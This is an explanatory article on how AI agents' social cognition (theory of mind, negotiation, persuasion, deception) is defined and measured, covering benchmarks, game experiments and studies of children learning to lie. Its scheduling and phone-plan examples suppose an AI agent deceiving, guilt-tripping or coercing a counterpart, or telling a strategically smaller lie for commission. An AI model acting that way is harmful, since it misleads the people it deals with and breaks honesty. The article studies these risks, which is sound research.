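# Social cognition in AI agents: why the skills that help people can also mislead them

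## What do evaluators mean by social cognition in a machine?

Social cognition is the ability to process social information and respond appropriately in social situations. Psychologists developed the idea to study people, and AI researchers now use the term for a group of abilities they test in machines: working out what others believe and intend, cooperating, negotiating, persuading and deceiving. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. The tests matter most for agents because reaching the goal often involves somebody else. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) gives the examples of a customer-service agent facing a user who wants compensation, a purchasing agent dealing with a seller who wants a higher price, and a scheduling agent reconciling people with competing constraints.

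Half of Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of whether agents act in their users' interests, consists of scheduling tasks. Suppose Anna asks her assistant, an agent with access to her calendar, to arrange a meeting with Ben tomorrow. Anna would like the late afternoon. Ben's assistant asks for nine o'clock, when Anna already has a call. Both are free at eleven, two and four. The benchmark gives the assistant a number from 0 to 1 for how much the user values each slot, and it gives the other side the reverse preferences, so Anna's best hour is Ben's worst. The other side's first request always clashes with something on the user's calendar, but at least three slots suit both.

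Anna's assistant first has to interpret the request. If Ben's side writes that nine would be ideal "but the day looks busy", the tone suggests that they might accept another time. The assistant then has to work out what Ben wants (perhaps an early finish) and what he doesn't know, such as which of Anna's hours are free. Both sides want to meet, so they have reason to cooperate, but they prefer different times, so they also have to negotiate. The assistant might try to persuade Ben that four o'clock is better for him too. It could also deceive him by claiming that Anna has no other free hour. It also needs some sense of social norms, because if Ben is a senior executive, pushing hard for the best slot may hurt Anna more than the slot would help her.

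Researchers differ in how they define these abilities. Microsoft uses the term "social reasoning" for understanding what the user wants, what the other side wants, and what information to reveal, protect or push back on. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* uses the same term for reasoning about another actor's preferences, incentives and likely behaviour to choose effective actions, which is closer to skill at a game. *CalBench* (2026), another scheduling test, treats the task as cooperation, in which the agents have to agree, disturb existing plans as little as possible and keep their commitments consistent. So the same task can test negotiation or cooperation, depending largely on the preferences the designers give the two sides.

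### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a fuller map in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026). To measure how far AI systems are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), with human cognition as the reference point, they list ten "cognitive faculties" that they expect a system to need to match the range of things people can do. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they draw on several of the eight, which makes failures in them harder to diagnose. If Anna's assistant offers Ben an hour that he has already refused, the fault may lie in its memory rather than in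 its understanding of Ben.

Burnell and colleagues divide social cognition into three parts. Social perception is the ability to interpret cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice or body language, few of which reach an agent that only exchanges text. Theory of mind is the ability to predict and explain behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, expectations and perspectives to others. Social skills are the ability to recognise, understand and act according to social norms or expectations, and they include four specific skills. Cooperation is working with others towards common goals, and negotiation is working with others towards conflicting goals. Deception is misleading others by hiding or disguising intentions or actions to achieve goals, and it fits a little awkwardly under social skills because most norms forbid it. Persuasion is influencing others' attitudes,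 beliefs or behaviour.

Burnell and colleagues warn that two of these skills, deception and persuasion, could each "be considered a harmful capability depending on the context". They give no such warning for theory of mind or negotiation, although a swindler needs both. A capability that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use, and by that definition it is hard to see why the warning should cover only deception and persuasion.

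The proposed measurement has three stages. Evaluators first give a system a broad set of tasks, each aimed at a specific ability and varied in difficulty and format. They keep the tasks private, or "held out", because correct answers would be weak evidence of ability if they had appeared in the system's training data. An independent party audits the tasks and the results. Evaluators next give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They then calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten results form its cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that beat the median person on nine faculties but fell far short on social cognition would fail at some real tasks that most people manage.

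This scheme suits social cognition less well than it suits memory. Unlike a memory test, a negotiation test needs an opponent, and the score depends on who the opponent is. Microsoft's designers handle this by setting every system against the same model. Burnell and colleagues note that the simplest way to get one figure for a faculty is to combine the results of all its tasks. Skill at deceiving would then raise a system's social-cognition score just as skill at cooperating would, and nobody could tell from the percentile which skill had raised it. Anyone who wants to know whether a system is safe to send to Ben needs the separate results.

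So far there is little to combine. Burnell and colleagues concede that existing benchmarks leave "large coverage gaps" in social cognition, as they do in metacognition, attention and learning. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so their answers can leak into training data. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the company's announcement of the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) counted social cognition among the five abilities where the gap is largest and invited outsiders to design new tests in a competition with $200,000 in prizes. The three profiles in the framework paper describe hypothetical systems.

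Burnell and colleagues ask what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so, which spares them from favouring any one way of building AI. For theory of mind this has a practical advantage. An evaluator can check whether Anna's assistant predicts Ben's reply correctly without first settling whether anything in the machine resembles human understanding. (They do not keep to the rule everywhere. Their appendix has a remark that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, and that is a claim about how.)

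However, good results can come from luck. If Ben's first offer happens to be four o'clock, an assistant that accepts any offer will get Anna her favourite hour. Microsoft therefore scores both outcome optimality and due diligence. Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent secured for its user, from 0 for the other side's best result to 1 for the user's best. Due diligence is how often the agent's choices match those of a fixed procedure for a competent advocate, who gathers information before acting, opens with a favourable proposal and concedes only when better options have run out. The diligence score can distinguish agents with similar outcome scores. In the half of the benchmark where agents buy goods for a user, all four models that Microsoft tested paid close to the highest acceptable price. GPT-4.1 mostly did so without gathering information or arguing for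 its user, while the three newer models mostly did so despite bargaining diligently.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a system can do when it has instructions or a reason to try, while propensity is how often it does something under given conditions. Anna may therefore know that an assistant could deceive Ben without knowing whether it will. Burnell and colleagues treat propensities separately from their ten faculties. They consider propensities critical to decisions about deployment, but think studying them requires its own tools.

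Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a formal reason for the separation. Item response theory, a standard mathematical model of test-taking, makes the probability of success depend on the gap between ability and difficulty:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change around the point where the two are equal, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). More ability always helps. A propensity works differently, because too much of it can cause failure as surely as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and multiply two curves:

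P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the system's position on a scale such as risk aversion, and the graph is a hill that peaks midway between the limits. The factor A raises the peak to 1, and a further adjustment steepens the sides when the band is narrow, so that the probability at each limit stays near one half. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so an over-cautious system that takes the certain $10 does worse than it could, and so does a reckless one that tries for the $500. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to the one for capability. Cooperativeness plausibly has the same shape in Anna's case. Her assistant never reaches an agreement if it has too little, and it lets Ben have nine o'clock if it has too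 much.

Capability and propensity are easy to confuse in practice. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues mention that a system with strong communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate would be less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. An evaluator who saw only the low score could not tell whether the system lacked the skill or did not use it. The mistake is more serious when an evaluator concludes that a system cannot deceive because it rarely does so in tests. An evaluator can measure capability by instructing the system to deceive, but measuring propensity requires leaving the choice to the system and counting how often it deceives.

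Instruments for the second job are still rough. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities. Seven concern influence over others, including cooperativeness (a preference for joint outcomes), competitiveness (a preference for coming out ahead) and Machiavellianism (the disposition to use other people for one's own ends). A system can score high on both cooperativeness and competitiveness, as a good player in a team game does. One language model wrote the questions and labelled each with the range of propensity that should lead to the right answer. A second model estimated the ranges without seeing the labels. Its estimates matched the labels exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions, and to within one step at both ends of the range on 83.2%. Romero and colleagues present this comparison as a check on the questions, and it does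 not measure how Machiavellian any AI system is.

Attempts at influence also need a measure of efficacy, which is how far an attempt changes what people believe or do. This is separate from how often a system tries to mislead people, since frequent attempts may convince nobody and rare ones may succeed nearly every time.

### The terms of influence

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is influencing someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour through communication. Suppose Anna's assistant is trying to get Ben to accept a meeting at four o'clock. It might point out, truthfully, that the sales figures arrive at three, so a later meeting can settle everything at once. This is rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence that the target can examine and reject. The assistant might instead dwell on how much Anna did for Ben last month and how hurt she would be if he refused. Playing on guilt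 in this way is a stock example of manipulation, which is persuasion that bypasses or subverts the target's reasoning. If the assistant falsely claims that Anna has no other free hour, it is using deception, which means causing a false belief in another because doing so serves the deceiver's goal. Declining to list Anna's appointments is different, since a human representative would also owe her confidentiality. The assistant might also warn that Anna will pull out of their joint project unless Ben agrees. This is coercion, or influence by threatening or imposing penalties, which worsens Ben's options but leaves his ability to reason intact.

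How these categories fit together is partly a matter of choice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, deception as a special case of manipulation, and coercion as distinct. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the same nesting and allows for messages that mix rational and manipulative elements, as many sales pitches do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that some philosophers have argued that manipulation is instead a kind of deception. "Bypassing reasoning" is also a disputed test for manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) discusses the objection that peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without seeming to bypass anything. All these labels describe the process of influence rather than its result, and sound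 reasons can still persuade someone to make a choice that harms them.

Applying such words to machines adds another difficulty, because many definitions of deception depend on belief and intent. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, points out that these concepts can be hard to apply to AI systems. Evaluators can partly avoid the problem by asking what a system does rather than how it does it. They can check whether a statement was false, whether it helped the system towards the goal in its instructions, and whether the false statements stop when they no longer help.

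Some authors use "persuasion" to mean only rational persuasion, which excludes manipulation and deception. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* uses it more broadly, to include both, partly because the obvious alternative, "influence", commonly covers coercion and exploitation as well. When experimenters who use the broad sense report that a model is persuasive, they may have counted readers convinced by invented statistics as well as readers convinced by good evidence.

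## Can AI systems tell what others believe and intend?

Anna's assistant can bargain with Ben, persuade him or deliberately mislead him only if it has some idea of what he believes and wants. Psychologists studied this ability, called theory of mind, in children long before anyone tested machines for it. Their best-known tool is the false-belief test, which Wimmer and Perner described in 1983. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The tester then asks the child where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

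A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished where Sally thinks the marble is from where it really is, while a child who answers "in the box" has only reported its real location. Sally's belief has to be false because, if nobody had moved the marble, a child could answer correctly without thinking about Sally. In another version, the unexpected-contents test, a child learns that a crayon box holds sweets and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

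### The first passes and the first doubts

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass both versions. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. Kosinski gave the models the story and an unfinished sentence, then recorded the probability they assigned to each ending. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of completing "She believes that the bag is full of". It gave "popcorn" 100% when the sentence described Sam opening the bag and looking inside. Kosinski compared the best model to a nine-year-old child and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously.

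The same month, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. When the bag was transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed it held chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a version of the marble story with a cat, Mark moved the cat, but GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he believed it was in its old place. Ullman suspected that the model was repeating a pattern from its training data, in which people in such stories look in the wrong place.

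Ullman argues that a few failures can outweigh many passes. He compares this to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would average the results and call it 99% successful at multiplying, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned a method.

Ullman's own results also show how unstable such tests can be. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36% when the unfinished sentence concerned what Sam loves eating. Ullman had first reported a failure here too, but later found that an accidental extra space in his prompt had changed the answer to chocolate. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container story step by step to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that the models often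 missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that misses this inference could reason well about beliefs and still give the wrong answer.

When Kosinski's paper appeared in a journal in 2024, it included results for 11 models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for it, so that no model could have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Also in 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tasks, and GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. However, *Understanding Large Language Models* warns that published tasks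 of this kind were probably in GPT-4's training data. Kosinski's new tasks are therefore cleaner evidence, though GPT-4's results on them were more modest.

### Predicting people and acting on the prediction

Passing a story test shows that a model can answer a question about someone's mind, but Anna also needs her assistant to act on the answer. If it could tell her that Ben would accept an afternoon meeting but then offered him nine in the morning, its ability to predict his response wouldn't help her. We seldom worry about this with people because they usually act on what they believe, as when someone who expects rain takes a coat.

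Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that language models offer no such assurance. They call the ability to predict what others will do *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them *functional* theory of mind. The literal score in their experiments is the percentage of the other player's moves that the model predicts correctly. The functional score is regret, the reward that a player misses by not giving the best possible response:

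regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over the rounds t = 1, …, T

Here rₜ is what the player earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned. Dividing by T gives the regret per round.

The first experiment was a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chose at random would have a regret of about 1 per round. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.048, but its actual regret was 0.971, hardly better than random play. A simple program that counted past moves and learned from its winnings had a regret of 0.083.

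The model's even mix of the three moves is the equilibrium strategy, so no opponent can exploit it, but it also fails to exploit an opponent who plays rock a hundred times in a row. Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play suits a closed world of ideal players, but point out that assistants mostly deal with people, who are not ideal players. They also told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its opponent was about to do. Its regret was still 0.238 per round, so failure to predict the opponent's moves cannot fully explain the poor play.

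A version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, showed the reverse pattern. It predicted just 63.7% of the one-move opponents' moves when asked, but its regret against them was only 0.074. Its regret rose to 0.906 against an opponent whose moves depended on the model's. A model can evidently adapt well without predicting well, or the reverse, and success against a very simple partner may not carry over to a slightly more complex one.

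In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar split without using a game. They wrote 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one story, a can of crisps has mould in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the till. The model then answers three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

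| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's score of 15% is well below guessing, so it was consistently wrong. It tended to label Mary's purchase unreasonable, which it would have been if she had known what the reader knows. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her pass. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When it was told to reason step by step, its reasoning relied on the danger of the snake, which the neighbour could not have known about. The false-belief test was designed to catch this mistake, which GPT-4o almost never makes when asked about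 a character's awareness.

Most models also did poorly on the behaviour question, so their errors do not seem to come only from ambiguity in the word "reasonable". Someone could call Mary's purchase unreasonable because buying mouldy crisps turns out badly whatever she knew, but the behaviour question does not have that problem. Gu and colleagues also kept only the stories that all three human judges found valid, and they report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than models do.

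### A missing ability or an unused one?

A model that fails to apply what it knows may lack the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or it may have that reasoning and not use it unprompted. Reminders help to tell these cases apart. When Gu and colleagues put each model's own answer about Mary's awareness back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour and 42.2% on judgment. A general instruction to think step by step helped much less, and left GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B below 40% on judgment.

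Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the characters' mental states in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%. Adding brief training on one answered question about a related story, which adjusted a small set of extra weights, raised it to 69.7%. The model therefore needed only a little help to predict behaviour much more accurately, although Saxena and colleagues caution that this improvement doesn't prove it had all the knowledge beforehand.

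The fixes had mixed results. Showing Llama an answered question in the prompt, without any training, raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, a test of how mental states change from scene to scene, worked examples raised Llama's score from 19.7% to only 32.6%. The exact scores also seem to depend on the method of testing. Gu and colleagues measured 54.6% on judgment for the same Llama model, more than twice what Saxena and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Both papers found a large gap between recognising a belief and predicting behaviour, so that finding is more trustworthy than any single score.

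### Tests in which the model has to play

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and newer models play the same two repeated games. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses in each round to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Shirking is the better choice unless the employer inspects. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect of it. To do well over 150 rounds, a player had to consider the employer's likely move and how the player's own choices would change it.

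People averaged 0.545 per round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 and chose to work in about 5% of rounds. When the prompt made it predict the employer's move before choosing, its average rose to 0.556. Riemer and colleagues had tried a similar remedy on Mixtral, an older model, in rock, paper, scissors. Its regret remained 0.643 per round even though the predictions it received were 92% accurate.

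Part of the improvement may have come from the models repeating the same move less often, rather than from predicting others better. The same prompt also helped Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were worse than chance, and groups that changed their move more often tended to earn more.

The second game was rock, paper, scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. The lowest level did not reason about the player's thinking, and the highest took account of what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 beat the human average at every level and did better as its opponents became more sophisticated. People did slightly worse against the more sophisticated programs, and a DeepSeek model did much worse. The comparison slightly favors GPT-5, because people had three seconds for each choice. Unlike Ben, the opponents also all followed fixed rules.

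At least one early failure has faded, since GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent in a simple repeated game and many older models could not. But its SimpleToM scores show that it still had trouble applying knowledge in everyday stories in August 2025. Weaker models struggle more widely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes stories generated to make models fail, on which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was poor at choosing suitable actions in simulated everyday situations. GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these experiments, and the models of 2026 may do better. Their success on Ullman's original alterations would prove little, because the alterations have been public since 2023 and, as Ullman pointed out, a model can learn from published examples.

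### Working back from actions to goals

Ben's beliefs are only half of what the assistant needs. It also has to work out intentions, including those of Anna, who will rarely spell out everything she wants. Cognitive scientists have a mathematical account of how this can be done, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described in 2009 as inverse planning. Planning starts from a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which goal would make them likely:

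P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is the probability of the goal before anyone acted. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability of the actions if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the final step is to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Anna writes to her assistant, "Order me something hot for the meeting", and leaves a half-finished order form open on the café's website. The assistant considers coffee and tea, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Anna has ticked oat milk on the form. The assistant estimates that she would tick it with probability 0.8 if she wanted coffee and 0.2 if she wanted tea. Multiplying each estimate by the starting probability of 0.5 gives 0.40 for coffee and 0.10 for tea. Dividing 0.40 by their sum, 0.50, gives a probability of 0.8 that she wants coffee.

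Then the assistant notices that she has also chosen a pot instead of a cup. It puts the probability of this at 0.3 if she wants coffee and 0.9 if she wants tea. The earlier result now serves as the prior, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for coffee and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for tea. The probability of coffee falls to 0.24 / 0.42, or about 0.57. Coffee remains ahead because the oat milk favoured it by four to one, while the pot favoured tea by only three to one. (The calculation assumes that, once the drink is settled, the choice of milk has no bearing on the choice of pot.)

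With a probability of 0.57 that Anna wants coffee, the assistant can order it or ask her. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to her, the wrong drink is worth 0, and an interruption subtracts 0.3. Asking is then worth 0.7. After the oat milk alone, ordering coffee had an expected value of 0.8, so the assistant should have ordered it. After the pot, ordering coffee has an expected value of only 0.57, so the assistant should ask. An assistant that kept only its best guess would have "coffee" in both cases and couldn't tell that it should ask in the second.

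The assistant can use what it knows about Anna to set the prior. If she had chosen tea at nine of her last ten meetings, it could start with a 0.1 probability that she wants coffee, and the same two choices would raise that to only about 0.13. It would then order tea without asking her. The method also has weaknesses that better arithmetic can't fix. If Anna is allergic to milk, her choice of oat milk reveals nothing about which drink she wants, and an assistant that doesn't know about the allergy will use the wrong likelihoods and be misled. If she wants hot chocolate, an assistant that has considered only coffee and tea can't reach the right answer.

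Actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. Anna might have chosen the pot only because she thinks the café has run out of cups. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, built a small world that includes both. A character stands beside a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket. The box and basket each hold apples, oranges or both, and he can only act on what he believes is inside. Walking to the basket is worth the effort only if he thinks the box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes. Anyone who sees him set off therefore learns something about both his tastes and his beliefs.

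Muchovej and colleagues used this world to check whether GPT-4o uses the same theory to predict actions and to explain them. They first asked it to predict the character's action from his beliefs and desires, and then to infer his beliefs and desires from his action. If both sets of answers came from a single theory, they would be related by Bayes' rule, but GPT-4o failed this test. It also fell short on a more lenient test, which accepted any inferred beliefs and desires as long as GPT-4o itself predicted the observed action from them. An assistant with this fault could name a plausible goal for Anna and then act as if she had a different one.

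One remedy is to leave the inference to a separate program. Ullman recommended combining language models with explicit models of theory of mind instead of waiting for the ability to emerge from more text. AutoToM (2025), by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, automates Bayesian inverse planning. The assistant's probabilities would then at least be consistent with one another, although they would be no better than the likelihoods used to compute them.

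### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

When Kosinski presented his first results, he argued that if models pass the standard tests, either they have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. If the tests do not measure it, psychologists would have to reconsider decades of work with children. Kosinski accepted that the models have theory of mind.

Ullman replied that one can accept these tests for people and still doubt machines that pass them. Psychologists know a good deal about a child apart from the test score. A child has met far less language than a language model has, and is unlikely to have learned the answer from thousands of similar stories. We also respond to the same words differently depending on their source. It is rude to ignore a person who wishes us a nice day, but not a recording set off by a motion sensor. *ToMBench* (2024) makes a related comparison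 with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. On this view, false-belief tests work well for people but have not been validated for machines.

Riemer and colleagues instead define theory of mind as a capability, by the problem it solves. On their view, a system that always responds well to other people has it, whether or not it contains anything like a model of their minds. They would still discard most existing tests, because the tests do not measure how a system behaves towards a partner. Muchovej and colleagues think that the inner workings also matter for practical reasons. A system with a general theory of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour should cope with situations far from its training data, whereas one that relies on familiar patterns may fail without warning.

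One study tested whether GPT-4o's answers stayed consistent when the setting changed but the logic did not. It replaced a box and a basket with two films at a festival, one starting in five minutes and the other in ninety, and replaced apples and oranges with action and romance. Every case in one setting had an exact counterpart in the other. GPT-4o's answers about beliefs carried over fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two settings. The correlation was 0.48 for its predictions of actions and only 0.18 for its inferences about desires.

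The last figure is hard to reconcile with a general theory of minds. The figure for actions is weaker evidence, because the two settings share the same logic but may demand different amounts of time or effort. Someone who would gladly walk fifty steps for an apple might not wait an hour and a half for a romance, and so could reasonably answer differently in the two settings. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1 because they define theory of mind as a single causal model that applies in every setting. They deliberately did not use human answers as the benchmark for this comparison, so it does not show how close to 1 people would come. They also tested only one model, in November 2024, and their expectation that others would do no better is a conjecture.

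Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of strategic thinking to each group's choices, which offers a way to compare how the groups reasoned as well as how they scored. In the employee game, the same model of second-order reasoning gave the best fit for people and for GPT-5. This mathematical model also reproduced how often people changed their move, but for GPT-5 it predicted a change in 43% of rounds when the true figure was 53%. People with higher estimates of second-order reasoning earned more. Among the language models, the links between the fitted estimates and behaviour were weaker and only partial, and Sohail and colleagues consider them uninterpretable because copies of one model play too much alike. Two groups with nearly equal payoffs may therefore have reasoned differently, as the objection predicts, but the evidence is too thin to settle the question.

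The objection is a good reason not to infer a general understanding of other people from a pass on a story test. It is much weaker against tests that use the behaviour one cares about. If Anna's assistant reliably offers Ben hours he will accept in many unfamiliar negotiations, she has evidence for relying on it in the next one, whatever produces the offers. The undated talk abstract *Evaluating AI Agents for Dangerous (Cognitive) Capabilities* argues for using games on similar grounds, and adds that failures matter because theory of mind also makes it possible for people to manipulate others. A low score on a story test is poor reassurance that a model can't be used for manipulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged three out of four characters in SimpleToM until it was given one more line stating what they knew, and anyone who wanted to use such a model against Ben could add that line.

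## Why can the same social skill help one person and harm another?

A speaker who wants to help a listener and one who wants to cheat her have most of their work in common. Each starts with a set of possible messages. For each message, the speaker predicts what the listener will believe after hearing it, and then what she will choose to do with that belief. The last step is to pick the message whose result is best by some objective:

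m* = the message m that maximises U(a(b(m)))

Here b(m) is the listener's belief after message m, a(b) is the choice she makes when she holds belief b, and U is the value the speaker puts on that choice. Theory of mind helps the speaker predict b(m) and a(b), but it doesn't determine U, which could depend on the listener's welfare, the speaker's commission or anything else. A speaker who learns to predict people better therefore gets better at pursuing whatever U is, which is the argument for calling social skill dual-use.

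Suppose a shopper is choosing between two phone plans. The basic plan is worth 60 to her. The premium plan is worth 100 if she turns out to be a heavy user and 20 if she doesn't. If p is the probability of heavy use, the premium plan has an expected value of 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p, which is more than 60 when p is above 0.5. She believes p is 0.3, which gives the premium plan an expected value of 44, so she intends to buy the basic one.

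A speaker who has seen the shopper's records now tells her that the probability is 70%, and she switches. If it really is 70%, her expected value rises from 60 to 76. If it is actually 10%, she still switches, but her expected value falls from 60 to 28. The speaker predicted her reaction equally well in both cases. The shopper can't tell them apart, because she leaves the shop expecting 76 either way.

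An honest adviser would tell her 70% in the first case and 10% in the second. A seller who earns a commission on premium plans would say 70% in both. When the truth is 70%, the two say the same thing, so a long record of good advice to heavy users reveals little about how the seller treats light ones. Better prediction helps both. An adviser who knows what the shopper believes can skip the prices, which she understands, and correct her estimate of her own use. A seller who knows that she switches at 50% can claim 55% instead of 70%, a smaller and perhaps safer lie.

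Prediction can harm the shopper only if the speaker's objective conflicts with her interests, she believes what the speaker tells her, and the speaker acts on its predictions. Many of the language models in the previous section failed to act on their predictions, which would make them bad at both advising and deceiving people.

### Children who learned to lie

Teaching children theory of mind and watching how they use it is about as close as anyone has come to testing this argument on people. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding et al., 2015) used a hiding game. A child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked wherever the child said, so the child could keep the sweet only by lying.

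The researchers chose 42 children, all about three years old, who had told the truth ten times out of ten. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, a summary of the study, the children knew they needed ten sweets to win their favourite sticker. The researchers randomly split the children into two groups, each of which had six training sessions, one every other day. One group did theory-of-mind tasks, including an unexpected-contents test with a pencil box. The control group learned about physical concepts and quantities.

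When the children played the hiding game again, those with theory-of-mind training lied in about six rounds out of ten, and the control group lied in fewer than two. These figures come from South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015), by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who also mentions how dismayed the children had been when they lost the sweets by being honest. They evidently wanted to win before the training, which seems to have given them a way to do so. Ding and colleagues found that the effect lasted more than a month.

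The same kind of training can also make children kinder, or at least more tactful. In *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave children disappointing presents, such as a rubbish bag or a crumpled piece of paper. The woman who claimed to have chosen the present asked each child whether they liked it. Children told a kind lie if they said yes to her but then admitted to somebody else that they didn't like it. The study followed 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had told her the truth about an earlier present. For four weeks, 32 of them had a weekly class on stories about characters' beliefs and intentions, while the other 34 discussed stories about physical events.

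Two weeks after the last class, the children were scored from 0 to 2, with one point for a kind lie and another for a plausible explanation to back it up. The first group averaged 0.81 and the second 0.21. Six months later the averages were 0.38 and 0.44, so the difference had disappeared. The stories were also a slightly flawed test of the idea, because some of them contained lies. In one, a girl who wants a turn on a swing gets her friend off it by inventing a message from the friend's mother. Gao and colleagues had removed a story about a white lie to avoid teaching the children the answer, but some children may still have learned that lying works, as well as learning about other minds.

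Studies without training have found similar results. Gao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found small links of about equal strength between theory of mind and both selfish and kind lies. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 109 Chinese preschoolers, those who understood that people can hold false beliefs told more lies that gained something for someone else.

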